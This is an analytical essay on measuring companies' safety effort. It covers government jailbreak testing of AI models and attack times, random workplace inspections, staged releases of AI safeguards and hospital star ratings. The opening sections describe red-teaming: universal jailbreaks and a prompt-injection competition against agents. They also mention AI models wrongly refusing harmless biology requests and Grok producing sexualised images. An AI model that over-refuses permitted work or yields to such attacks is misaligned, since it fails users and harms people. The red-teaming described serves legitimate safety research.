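Companies have much less control over how long a skilled outsider takes to break their safeguards than over counts of their papers and staff. The UK government's AI Security Institute measures that time and infers the companies' effort from it.

Testers at the UK AI Security Institute pose as criminals and look for a "universal jailbreak", a way of getting a system to answer a broad range of requests that it should refuse. They record how many hours a specialist needs to find one. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, answers obtained this way are nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards, but such a model can still be wrong. The institute cautions in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that its measure doesn't capture whether the information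 is correct or whether a novice could use it.

### The times

The institute's best-known result compares two leading systems released six months apart, both tested on biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to defeat the first system's safeguards, using a publicly known weakness. The second system's took over 7 hours and required a new attack. Xander Davies, who leads the testing team, gave more of the team's times, all approximate, in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025).

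| Comparison | Easier to defeat | Harder to defeat | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | over 7 hours | 42 |
| Recent systems from two providers | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 10 |
| One system, other harmful requests against biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours | 30 |
| Open-weight systems against closed ones | not given | not given | 15 |

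Anyone can download an open-weight system and remove its protections, and the developer can't repair copies on other people's computers. The institute had defeated the safeguards of every system it had tested, open or closed.

Newer figures mostly concern hacking. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that Davies's team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that the institute had found universal jailbreaks for hacking requests in every round of testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the ones the institute reported, but the institute expected to find more like them. For its later model GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gives a refusal rate instead of a time. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of hacking-related jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for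 GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparing these figures with the 7 hours would not show a reliable trend, because they cover a different subject and the testers' access may also have differed.

According to the institute, some systems resist attack for much longer than others, and general capability explains little of the difference. It concludes from this that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on the effort and resources companies put into them. If this is right, attack time is a proxy for safety effort that doesn't rely on what companies disclose.

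### How little one pair of times fixes

The first premise is plausible, but the 42-fold ratio is weak evidence of how much harder the second system is to break. Finding an attack depends partly on luck, and the institute reports only one attack time for each system. A tester who happened to try the right idea first might have broken the second system in an hour.

A simple model of luck is that a tester has the same chance of success in every minute, however long the work has already taken. Attack times then follow an exponential distribution. Let $\theta$ be the true ratio of the two systems' average attack times, and $R$ the ratio that one test of each happens to produce. Then

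$$P\left(\frac{R}{\theta} \le x\right) = \frac{x}{1+x}.$$

This probability is 2.5% when $x$ is 1/39 and 97.5% when $x$ is 39. The 95% interval for the true ratio therefore runs from 42/39 (about 1.1) to 42 × 39 (about 1,640). Two equally resistant systems would produce a ratio at least this large in that direction only 2.3% of the time, so the second system is probably harder to defeat, but it could be slightly harder or a thousand times harder.

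Real attack times may vary less than this. If every attack takes at least an hour of preparation, very short times become rare and the interval narrows. But the 10-minute result shows that very short times occur when a suitable attack is already known.

How the institute chose this pair also matters, because it presents the pair as an example. If it had tested ten equally resistant systems once each, the longest time would be at least 42 times the shortest in about 48% of cases under the same model. Chance alone is still not a convincing explanation, because the testers defeated the first system with a public attack and had to invent one for the second. The other comparisons in the table also point to real differences.

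The UK government overstated the evidence when it called the result "a roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations. The institute doesn't name the systems or say that they came from the same company, and the times it reports for recent systems from two providers differ by a factor of ten. Part of the improvement could be a difference that already existed between companies six months earlier.

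*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) also found large differences, using a different method. The team tried the same 1,500 attacks on several companies' systems for FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit. They counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five areas, such as biology or hacking. They estimated that finding a universal attack by random search would cost an attacker $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. No attack was universal against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. For those two, FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives only a lower bound of $14,000.

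### How much capability explains

The evidence for the second premise comes from a public competition in March and April 2025, which *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes. Nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules, for instance by revealing another patient's medical records. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded. The organisers, who included the institute, then collected 4,700 of the best attacks and ran them against 19 models.

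In a linear fit, models' scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, accounted for only 9.7% of the variation in their resistance (R² = 0.097). For example, GPT-4.5 was much larger and more capable than GPT-4o, but it wasn't correspondingly harder to attack.

An R² of 0.097 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31, with more capable models resisting slightly better. If the calculation used all 19 models and they were independent, the 95% interval for the correlation would run from −0.17 to 0.67. At the upper end, capability would explain 45% of the variation, so the data are compatible with both no relationship and a substantial one. The result may change with the choice of models, as may the results for safety benchmarks that correlate with capability.

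The relationship may also depend on the kind of attack. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measured how much computing power attacks use and found that larger models were much more resistant to attacks that use a lot of it, but hardly more resistant to those that use little. A single correlation would average over both kinds of attack.

The competition's attacks targeted agents doing jobs such as shopping or handling records, while the 10 minutes and 7 hours that the institute wants to explain concern biological misuse. Companies have built special protections against biological misuse, so capability probably matters even less there, but the competition can't establish that.

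Even if the 9.7% were exact, the rest would include luck and the choice of attacks as well as effort.

### From safeguards to effort

The institute has evidence for its conclusion beyond the correlation. It has worked with most of the leading companies, reporting weaknesses and testing the repairs. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI let it read the safety monitor's written reasoning, the exact wording of the system's policies, and the labels the filters assigned as the attacks happened. The institute can therefore see which protections a company has added and whether the institute's attacks then become harder. It reports that the gains in protection against biological misuse followed extra safety training, real-time monitoring and faster repairs at several companies.

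This is good evidence that added safeguards lengthen attack times, but weaker evidence about what the safeguards cost. The Star reports that the institute's researchers aren't told how the leading models are trained, and the institute publishes no staff numbers or budgets with its attack times. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* attributes the strongest safeguards to more than a year of steady investment, but gives no figures either.

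Attack time can be a poor measure of safety effort when a system has a known weakness. Suppose Alder spends a year improving its filter but overlooks one attack that criminals have already published. A tester tries that attack first and succeeds in 10 minutes. An Alder engineer repairs the weakness in an afternoon, and the next tester needs 7 hours. The repair appears to have produced a 42-fold gain, but only because the first test missed the year's work on the filter. The same may have been true of the institute's first system, since the attack that defeated it was already public.

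As with some benchmark scores, Alder could raise its attack time with little work by making its chatbot refuse every biology question. In OpenAI's tests on one set of harmless biology requests, GPT-5.4 wrongly refused about 30% and GPT-5.6 Sol about 1%. The UK AI Security Institute says subjects with fewer legitimate uses may be easier to defend, so some of the gap between biology and other subjects could exist even if companies worked equally hard on both.

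According to Timm and colleagues, developers could meet their minimum standard by adopting publicly described defences already in use elsewhere. A company that copied those defences could spend a fraction of what their inventor spent and still have safeguards that take experts as long to defeat.

OpenAI has published one figure for its effort, more than 700,000 chip-hours (measured in units of Nvidia's older A100 chip) spent on automated searches for universal jailbreaks before and around the launch of GPT-5.6. That equals about 80 chips running for a year, which is a real expense, but all the chips that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could have done it in less than half an hour. After this work, the success rate of the best attack from the searches fell from 10% of hacking tasks to zero. The institute still found other attacks, often within hours, so a short attack time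 doesn't show that a company made no effort.

### Effort where the testers look

The 30-fold gap within a single system is a reason not to use biological misuse to represent a company's whole safety effort. Davies attributes the gap to companies' deliberate investment in blocking a narrow set of requests. Grok shows a similar pattern. Timm and colleagues found ten expert-designed attacks that were universal for biology against Grok 4.3 and none against Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, the number of universal attacks stayed about the same or rose.

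Concentrating on biology may be sensible, because a biological weapon could kill far more people than most other misuse. But companies know that outsiders test it heavily. If Alder moved ten engineers from hacking to biology, the time needed to defeat its biology safeguards could rise while its total safety effort stayed the same. The gaps between kinds of harm can be smaller than 30-fold. *Risk Under Pressure* found differences of up to about fivefold within one model, measured in computing power.

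### Who attacks, and with what access

Attack time depends on the attacker as well as the safeguard. Davies calls it a "pretty rough metric" and says that whenever defenders have made progress, his team has developed more sophisticated attacks. If the team became twice as fast in the six months between its two tests, the 7-hour attack would have taken 14 hours at its earlier speed, and the ratio would be 84 instead of 42. If attack times stop rising, safeguards may still be improving, but only as fast as attackers are.

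An attacker's skill can also change how far apart two systems appear. In FAR.AI's tests, 63 of 1,000 randomly assembled attacks were universal against Grok 4.5 and 18 were against Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker choosing among them at random would need about 16 attempts on average to find a universal attack against Grok and 56 against Gemini, a ratio of 3.5. One experienced specialist designed another 500 attacks, of which 385 were universal against Grok and 231 against Gemini. Choosing at random among those would take an average of 1.3 attempts for Grok and 2.2 for Gemini, a ratio of 1.7. Gemini's stronger protection would therefore slow a novice considerably but make little difference to that specialist.

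The institute expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts did to develop an attack like the 7-hour one. But a novice who uses an attack that an expert has published needs almost no time.

Results also depend on the testers' access. OpenAI points out that real attackers couldn't have seen the information it gave the institute about GPT-5.6. That information probably made the attacks faster, so a company that opens its safeguards to inspection can look weaker than one that keeps them secret. FAR.AI's team had only ordinary access to GPT-5.6 Sol, tested it after OpenAI's repairs, and excluded attacks that adapt to the system's replies. These differences could explain why the team found no universal jailbreak in a system that the institute had repeatedly defeated.

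### What more tests would add

Repeating the tests would narrow the interval around the 42-fold ratio. The figures in the table hold if attack times are exponentially distributed and the average times still differ by a factor of 42.

| Independent tests of each system | 95% interval for the true ratio |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 to 1,640 |
| 5 | 11 to 156 |
| 10 | 17 to 103 |
| 20 | 22 to 79 |

One team can't produce these repetitions, because once it has found an attack it can reuse it in minutes. The tests need several teams that haven't shared their findings. Each team should attack both systems, so that a fast team shortens both times. Half the teams should start with one system and half with the other, since what they learn from the first may help with the second. A team that runs out of time should report "not defeated in 40 hours", because leaving out the failures would make the strongest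 systems look easier to break.

If FAR.AI's 1,000 random attacks were independent, the 95% interval for the 3.5-fold difference between Grok and Gemini would run from about 2.1 to 5.9. But all of those attacks came from one toolkit. More attempts with the same toolkit would narrow the interval further without showing how the systems compare under different attacks.

The teams would also need common rules for reporting. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that companies report how easily people can bypass their safeguards, how the results vary between biological risks, and how often the safeguards block harmless requests. It also recommends that they report how adequate the safeguards are for each major version of a product, because customers with special access may have weaker protections. Readers could use these figures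 to tell whether a long attack time came from a well-designed filter or from a chatbot that refuses to discuss biology.

Even with better measurements of attack time, no one could use them to estimate effort without knowing how they relate to spending. An auditor could study this by recording what a company spent on a particular safeguard and having independent teams attack the system with and without it. If ten companies allowed this, outsiders could see whether the companies that spent more gained more hours of resistance, and how often a cheap fix gained just as many.

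## Random workplace inspections: estimating injuries that did not happen

The time an expert needs to defeat a safeguard measures the safeguard's strength, but the harm it prevents also depends on how many people would have attacked and what they would have done. Workplace safety researchers have come closer to measuring prevented harm by studying random inspections. From 1996 to 2006, California's safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly chose some firms in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar firms that were not chosen.

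### Why an ordinary comparison misleads

In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) said that about half of American safety inspections follow an accident or a complaint. Inspected firms therefore tend to have more injuries than other firms, which can make inspections appear to cause injuries.

Comparing the same firms before and after an inspection can mislead in the other direction. Suppose 1,000 equally safe firms each average two injuries a year. Because injury counts are partly luck, about 53 will have five or more injuries in a given year, with an average of 5.4. If inspectors visit those firms and achieve nothing, the average will still fall to about two the next year, a drop of 63% due to regression to the mean.

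Regression to the mean can also make voluntary schemes look more effective than they are. The federal agency, OSHA, runs Voluntary Protection Programs that recognise workplaces with good safety and admit only those with below-average injury rates. Levine imagines 100 average firms that adopt the programme's methods, which in his example have no effect. Two years later some firms have fewer injuries by luck, and only those can join. The members then appear to have improved because of the programme.

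### What a lottery adds

The counterfactual is the average number of injuries that the inspected firms would have had without an inspection. Since the lottery doesn't depend on a firm's past injuries or the quality of its managers, a large group of firms that it picks should differ only by chance from a large group that it doesn't pick. The average number of injuries at the firms that weren't picked can therefore be used to estimate the counterfactual. This works only for averages, so the study can't be used to identify which of the 409 firms avoided an injury.

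The California study fell a little short of this ideal because the researchers didn't know which firms had been in the draw. They had to pair each inspected firm with an uninspected one in the same industry and region for comparison. Both firms had a single site, and the uninspected one had at least ten employees and no inspection in the previous two years. If several firms qualified, the researchers chose the one closest in size to the inspected firm.

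Levine told Congress that the study was a randomised trial. The US Department of Labor, in a review with the same title as the study, classed it as nonexperimental and rated the evidence "moderate". The department has the better argument about the design, because inspectors had some discretion to skip firms, so the comparison group may include a few that were randomly selected but never inspected. But the department also found that injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections, so this weakness probably matters little.

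Cal/OSHA set up the lottery to improve compliance, not for research. According to Capital & Main, the researchers spent five years extracting the inspection records from an unfamiliar magnetic tape format and matching firms' names and addresses to other databases.

### Difference-in-differences

The researchers compared how much injuries changed in each group, a method called difference-in-differences. Here is an invented example, with average injuries per firm.

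| | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspected firms | 10 | 7 | −3 |
| Comparison firms | 9 | 8 | −1 |

Looking only at the inspected firms suggests that each inspection prevented three injuries. But injuries also fell by one at the comparison firms, so the inspected firms would probably have gone from ten to nine anyway. The estimated effect is

$$(7-10)-(8-9) = -2,$$

or two injuries prevented per firm. Any lasting difference between the groups, such as older machinery at the inspected firms, drops out of the calculation.

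The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without inspections the average number of injuries would have changed by the same amount in both groups. Similar trends in earlier years make this more believable but can't prove it, because the assumption is about what would have happened later.

The assumption fails if something else changes at the same time for only one group. Suppose an insurer that covers only the inspected firms starts offering free safety training that year, and the training prevents 1.5 injuries per firm. The inspections then prevented only 0.5 injuries per firm, but the calculation still gives two. If the insurer trained both groups and the training worked equally well in each, its effect would cancel out.

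The comparison firms may also react to the inspections. *Organizational and Geographic Spillover Effects of Regulatory Inspections* examines whether an inspection changes injury rates at neighbouring workplaces and at other sites with the same owner. If a manager repairs a guard rail after inspectors visit the factory next door, the comparison group also becomes safer, so the estimate is too small.

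### What the California inspections prevented

Levine and colleagues estimated that a random inspection reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%. Their published confidence intervals match these estimates only if read on a logarithmic scale. Converted to percentages, the intervals run from about 2% to 16% for injuries and from 8% to 40% for costs. Inspections very probably helped, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. The larger fall in costs may mean that inspections reduced serious injuries more than minor ones, but the intervals overlap enough that the difference could be due to chance.

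The meaning of "no detectable job loss" also depends on how precise the estimates are. The interval for employment runs from a fall of 0.5% to a rise of 5.8%, so any job loss was probably small. The interval for sales runs from a fall of 8.4% to a rise of 8.8%, so a substantial loss is still possible.

The study measures how inspections affected injuries but doesn't record what each firm did or spent in response. It is good evidence about safety outcomes but would be little help in ranking the firms by safety effort. It also concerns everyday injuries, and Texas City showed that these are a poor guide to the risk of an explosion.

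### A federal lottery

Random selection was better documented in a federal programme. Each year OSHA listed the workplaces that had reported the highest injury rates. If a local office couldn't inspect every workplace on its list, it entered the number it could inspect, and software picked that many at random. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) uses the lists for 2001 to 2010. The researchers therefore knew which workplaces had not been picked and didn't have to find similar ones for comparison.

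The lottery decided where inspectors were supposed to go, but they didn't always follow it. Johnson and colleagues report in an appendix that within four years of the draw year, inspectors had visited 78% of the workplaces the lottery picked and 28% of those it passed over. Comparing all the workplaces picked with all those passed over, whether or not they were inspected, is fair but understates the effect of an inspection. If an inspection prevents 8% of injuries and the groups' inspection rates differ by 50 percentage points, their injuries will differ by only about 4%.

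The published estimate is that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a review by the foundation that funded the work, reports a smaller effect from the researchers' preplanned analysis. Being selected for inspection reduced serious injuries by 3%, and being inspected reduced them by 4%. The p-value was 0.07, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

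Part of the gap between 4% and 9% arises because inspectors later visited some workplaces that were not selected in the lottery, and the planned analysis did not account for those visits. By Arnold Ventures' figures, inspectors visited about 80% of the selected workplaces and 24% of the others. Dividing 3% by that difference (0.56) gives about 5%. The remaining gap presumably comes from differences in the sample, the years covered and the method. A single estimate should probably fall between 4% and 9%, with some caution about the top of that range.

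Both figures are well below the average in the wider literature. *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections* (Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies from Europe and North America and found a 25% lower risk of injury at inspected workplaces (interval 3% to 43%). Many of those studies had no random assignment, so the lotteries are a better guide to the size of the effect.

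### Where inspections do the most good

Inspecting the workplaces with the most injuries doesn't necessarily prevent the most injuries. Suppose an inspection would prevent one of the 20 injuries a year at one warehouse and three of the 10 at another. An agency that chooses sites by past injuries would inspect the first, although it could prevent three times as many injuries at the second.

Johnson and colleagues used machine learning to predict where inspections would prevent the most injuries. They estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries with the same number of inspections. Choosing the workplaces with the most predicted injuries would have prevented nearly as many. In *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, published in The Regulatory Review, they estimate the gain at up to 16,000 fewer injured workers over the decade.

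They could check their predictions of serious injuries against the injuries that later occurred. Among workplaces not picked in the lottery, the predictions explained about 70% of the variation. They could run a similar check for the workplaces that were picked. But they couldn't check the predicted benefit of inspection for any particular workplace, because that depends on how many injuries it would have had if the lottery had gone the other way.

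### When better reporting looks like more harm

Safety effort can raise the number of recorded injuries while reducing the number that happen. Inspectors often find a firm's injury log incomplete and order the firm to keep a better one. Levine describes an extreme case from the late 1980s, when OSHA fined a few large factories millions of dollars for poor records. Reported injury rates at very large factories then more than doubled.

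Suppose a firm has 100 injuries a year and records 60% of them. An inspection prevents ten injuries and persuades the firm to record 80% of the rest. The log goes from 60 injuries to 72, a rise of 20%, although the firm has become safer. If $R$ is the number of recorded injuries, $e$ the share of injuries prevented and $q$ the share recorded, then

$$\frac{R_{\text{after}}}{R_{\text{before}}} = (1-e)\,\frac{q_{\text{after}}}{q_{\text{before}}}.$$

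Here, an increase in recording from 60% to 67% would be enough to hide the whole improvement.

To avoid this problem, Levine and colleagues used workers' compensation claims, because an inspection doesn't change a firm's incentives to record them. Johnson and colleagues had to rely on injuries that workplaces reported to OSHA. They point out that inspections could also bias these counts downward, since a manager might report fewer injuries to avoid another visit. They focused on injuries serious enough to keep someone off work, which are harder to miscount, and repeated the analysis without any workplace that OSHA had ever cited for poor records.

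An AI company faces the same difficulty when it makes abuse easier to report or hires more people to look for it. If Alder's new monitoring team finds twice as many ransomware attempts, misuse may have doubled, or the team may be finding attempts that nobody noticed before.

### What researchers have done for AI

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used the staged release of a safeguard on a commercial chatbot to estimate how much harm the safeguard prevented, though some related work comes close.

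The clearest example is an experiment with nearly 1,000 high school students, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2025). Some students practised mathematics with a tutor that behaved like ordinary ChatGPT, some used a version with instructions designed to protect learning, and some had no AI. While they had access, students with the plain tutor earned grades 48% higher than those without AI, and students with the safeguarded tutor earned grades 127% higher. Once they lost access, students who had used the plain tutor did 17% worse than those who had never had AI. The safeguards largely removed this harm.

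A test given only during practice would have made the plain tutor look helpful. The later test worked because every student took it, so measuring the harm didn't depend on anyone noticing and reporting a problem. Few of the harms that worry AI companies most are as common or as easy to test for.

*Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two trials of automated filters on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours. The filters resemble Alder's, although they screened people's writing rather than a chatbot's. Each trial randomly assigned 100,000 users to see the site with or without a filter. The first filter acted only after someone had reported a comment and reduced views of offensive comments by 12%. The second scored posts as soon as they appeared and reduced views of offensive posts by 95%.

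Neither filter detectably changed how often people visited or how much they posted, including how many offensive posts they wrote. The trials found a large reduction in exposure but no sign that it led to better behaviour. However, each author's readers included people with and without the filter, so authors in both groups lost some of their audience. If losing readers discourages offensive posts, this design would miss that effect.

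### A law and a shutdown in the same week

Researchers can also use the date of a new policy. On 28 April 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act against sexual images published without consent, including AI-generated ones. A week later MrDeepfakes, a large website for such images, shut down. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examines three other sites that host them.

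For each site, the researchers built a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of the site's other sections that had closely tracked the deepfake section before the events. They used it to predict how many deepfake posts there would have been without the events. On one site, the deepfake section had 737 more posts a week than predicted. The researchers repeated the calculation for 26 other sections, as if each had been the target, and none diverged as sharply from its prediction.

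This is good evidence that posting rose on that site, but it doesn't show how much of the rise the law caused. The rise began in mid-March, weeks before the House vote and around a British deadline for websites to assess their illegal content. The shutdown also gave MrDeepfakes' users a reason to move. MrDeepfakes had recorded about 49,000 posts in seven years, or roughly 130 a week on average, so displaced users are unlikely to explain all of the 737 unless MrDeepfakes had become much busier or people post differently on the two sites. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro treat the vote and the shutdown as one combined event. They found no evidence that the sites were taking images down.

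### Staged releases

Companies often release products in some countries first, so researchers can compare users who have the product with users who don't yet. Change.org gave its AI writing tool to users in the United States, Britain and Canada, and to users in Australia eleven weeks later. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) compared the changes in petitions using difference-in-differences. The tool wasn't a safeguard, but a company could release a filter in the same way. This would be easier to defend than permanently withholding alerts from some hospital patients, because everyone would soon get the filter.

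xAI created a possible natural experiment in January 2026, after people had used Grok to undress women and children in photographs. According to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026), by 9 January users of the social network X needed a paid subscription to make images with Grok, while the separate Grok app still allowed it free. Kapoor (2026), in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, reported that X announced further restrictions on 14 January. No published study appears to have compared X with the app over those five days.

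Such a study would have a good way to measure harm. Digital Watch's *Analysis reveals Grok generated 3 million sexualised images* describes an estimate based on a random sample of 20,000 images from more than 4.6 million. Sampling error would be only about 30,000 images either way, so classification mistakes matter more. The estimate also doesn't depend on victims finding and reporting the images.

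The comparison would be weaker, because people blocked on X could switch to the app. Suppose harmful images on X fell from 1,000 a day to 400, while those on the app rose from 200 to 500 as users moved. Difference-in-differences would give a reduction of 900 a day, but the total would have fallen by only 300.

The timing would also be a problem, because xAI acted during a surge that followed the launch of a new editing feature, and some of the surge might have faded anyway. *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet, 2026) found a related error in a study of whether AI helps scientists write more papers. That study dated each scientist's adoption of AI from the first month in which a detector flagged one of their abstracts. Scientists were more likely to be flagged in months when they had more papers, so adoption tended to coincide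 with productive months. When Renault and colleagues assigned the flags at random, they still found a similar apparent rise in output. A company that introduces a safeguard after its worst month could make the opposite mistake, crediting the safeguard with a fall in incidents that would probably have happened anyway.

### What incident records would need

*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) shows that current records are far from supporting such estimates. It analyses 185 reports of harm to people's mental health. Most involved ChatGPT, which may reflect its popularity, and no system existed for collecting reports. In April 2025, OpenAI introduced memory across conversations and acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering. If cases rose afterwards, the cause could be either change or growth in the number of ChatGPT users.

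To separate such causes, a company would need to record:

- when the conversation and the harm took place, since a report may arrive months later (the median user in the 185 reports had used a chatbot for a year);
- which version of the model the person used, and which safeguards were active at the time;
- how many people used each version without any known harm, so that researchers can calculate rates;
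- how the incident came to light, and when the company changed its reporting form or the number of staff looking for incidents;
- when each group of users received a safeguard, and why the company chose that date.

Grading regular random samples of conversations the same way before and after a release would help separate a change in harm from a change in reporting. Researchers would also need to know whether users could get the same help from another company's chatbot.

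Some harms are too rare to compare between groups, even with perfect records. Suppose Alder gives its ransomware filter to a random half of its users for a year, and investigators trace two attacks to that half and six to the other. If the filter had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur 29% of the time. Alder would do better to count something more frequent, such as how often the chatbot supplies working malicious code in a random sample of conversations. Alder could then learn within weeks whether the filter blocks the code, but it would still have to estimate how many of those conversations would have led to an attack.

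## Combining weak signs: hospital star ratings and a worked estimate

Each sign of safety effort described so far can mislead on its own, but several together may be more reliable. One way to combine them is a latent-variable model, which treats the signs as noisy measures of one hidden, or "latent", quality. It estimates both that quality and how much each sign should count. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the US agency that runs public health insurance for older people, used such a model to rate hospitals from one to five stars. CMS switched to simple averages in 2021, after some hospitals' ratings had jumped for reasons the hospitals couldn't predict.

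### How the model sets the weights

Adelman (2020), in *An Efficient Frontier Approach to Scoring and Ranking Hospital Performance*, writes the model as

$$y_i = \nu_i + \delta_i f + \varepsilon_i.$$

Here $y_i$ is a hospital's score on measure $i$, $\nu_i$ is the average score on that measure, and $f$ is the hospital's hidden quality. The last term is an error particular to the measure, assumed to be unrelated to the errors in the other measures. The loading $\delta_i$ is the correlation between the measure and the hidden quality when the measures are standardised.

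Nobody can observe $f$, so the model works out the loadings from how the measures correlate with one another. The idea is sensible. If two thermometers agree across many patients and a third doesn't, most people would trust the two. Because the errors are unrelated, the correlation between any two measures must equal the product of their loadings. For three measures A, B and C, this gives

$$\delta_A = \sqrt{\frac{r_{AB}\,r_{AC}}{r_{BC}}}.$$

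If all three correlations are 0.5, every loading is about 0.71 and the measures count equally. A measure with loading $\delta$ has a weight in the final score proportional to $\delta/(1-\delta^2)$, which grows quickly as the loading approaches 1. A measure with a loading of 0.9 counts about 23 times as much as one with a loading of 0.2.

The model works poorly when more than one quality drives the measures. In one of Adelman's examples, B and C still correlate with A at 0.5 but with each other at only 0.25. The formula then gives A a loading of 1, so the model treats A as a perfect measure and ignores B and C. In another example, A correlates only with B, and C only with D. The model allows only one hidden quality, so it puts all the weight on whichever pair correlates more strongly, even if the difference is tiny.

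Suppose a hospital scores 80 on measures A and B and 50 on C and D, in a year when only A and B count. The next year it improves to 85 on A and B and 60 on C and D, but across the country C and D have become slightly more correlated than A and B, so now only C and D count. The hospital's score falls from 80 to 60, although it improved on all four measures.

### Why hospitals' stars jumped

*Overall Hospital Quality Star Rating on Hospital Compare Public Input Request* (2019), by YNHHSC/CORE, the Yale research centre that developed the ratings for CMS, describes the method and its problems. CMS sorted 57 measures into seven groups. Mortality, readmissions, safety and patients' experience counted for 22% each, and the other three groups for 4% each. A separate latent-variable model for each group set the weights of its measures. An algorithm then sorted the hospitals' overall scores into five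 clusters, one for each star rating.

The model worked well for mortality, where hospitals with low death rates for one condition tended to have low death rates for others. The loadings ranged from 0.3 to 0.75, and none moved by more than 0.05 from one period to the next.

Safety differed because one of its eight measures, PSI-90, dominated. PSI-90 itself combines ten complications, such as pressure ulcers and falls that break a hip. Its loading was usually above 0.9, while no other measure's was above 0.2. For a hospital with an average volume of patients on every measure, Adelman's formula with the February 2019 loadings gives PSI-90 about 92% of the weight and the six infection measures about 4% combined.

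This dominance depended heavily on CMS's decision to give more influence to results that covered more patients, because larger numbers are less noisy. But some safety measures counted patients and others counted days, such as days with a catheter, so the volumes weren't comparable. YNHHSC/CORE recalculated the February 2019 loadings in three other ways from the same hospital results.

| How the model allowed for noise | PSI-90 | Hip and knee complications | Bloodstream infections |
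|---|---|---|---|
| Volume (the method in use) | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Logarithm of volume | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.53 |
| Confidence intervals | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| No allowance | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.62 |

In May 2018 CMS showed hospitals the ratings it planned to publish in July. PSI-90 had new data, a new coding system and new weights for its components. According to Adelman, most of the safety weight had moved to complications from hip and knee surgery, which affect far fewer patients. Rush University Medical Center in Chicago fell from five stars to three, despite improving on many measures. According to *Rush University Medical Center* in Becker's Hospital Review, Rush calculated that the hip and knee measure made up 98% of the safety score. Becker's dates the shift to the December 2017 ratings, but CMS found unusually sharp changes in safety scores between December 2017 and July 2018, which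 supports Adelman's date.

YNHHSC/CORE found that 152 of 3,630 hospitals (4.2%) moved by two or more stars in the July 2018 ratings, compared with 1.9% and 0.8% in the previous two rounds. CMS decided not to publish those ratings, and it changed how it counted the volume behind the infection measures before the next release in February 2019. Chicago Booth's *A Problem with Hospital Ratings* reports that PSI-90 then dominated again and Rush got four stars.

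YNHHSC/CORE gives PSI-90 a loading of 0.88 for July 2018. This seems to contradict Adelman, but YNHHSC/CORE probably recalculated the figure with the new method. If so, the change in method was enough to move most of the safety weight back to PSI-90, though CMS's advisers had expected it to make little practical difference.

Adelman compares the system to a teacher who announces at the end of term how much each test counted. The Federation of American Hospitals (FAH, 2020) called it a "moving target" and urged CMS to suspend the ratings until it had dealt with the concerns. Adelman acknowledges that the model had one advantage. Nobody had to choose the weights within a group by hand, so CMS could add or drop measures without reopening an argument about how much each should count.

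### Simple averages

CMS announced in *CY 2021 Medicare Hospital Outpatient Prospective Payment System* (2020) that it would use simple averages from 2021, mainly so that hospitals could predict the weights. The National Quality Forum had put the proposal to an expert panel that September, and the panel supported it. If a hospital reports all eight safety measures, each now makes up an eighth of its safety score.

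The switch itself changed some hospitals' ratings substantially. Relias Media's *Latest CMS Star Ratings Include Welcome Changes* quotes a consultant who was working with hospitals that had dropped from five stars to three and thought that abandoning the model had affected scores more than any other change. The American Hospital Association's *Understanding CMS' Changes to Hospital Overall Star Ratings* (2022) reports that ratings also remain volatile for hospitals that report few measures. Quality Reporting Center's *Overall Hospital Quality Star Ratings* (2026) reports that only about 53% of hospitals kept the same rating from 2025 to 2026, although CMS had also added six measures.

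A good average can hide a weakness. Some hospitals that scored in the bottom 25% for safety still earned five stars, so in 2026 CMS capped hospitals in that group at four stars, which affected 15. From 2027, hospitals in that group will lose one star unless they have only one.

Equal weights also count a fact twice if two measures repeat it. Suppose the errors in $k$ measures each have a variance of 1 and correlate with one another at $r$. The variance of the error in their average is

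$$\frac{1+(k-1)r}{k}.$$

Ten measures whose errors correlate at 0.5 give 0.55, which is slightly worse than two measures with unrelated errors.

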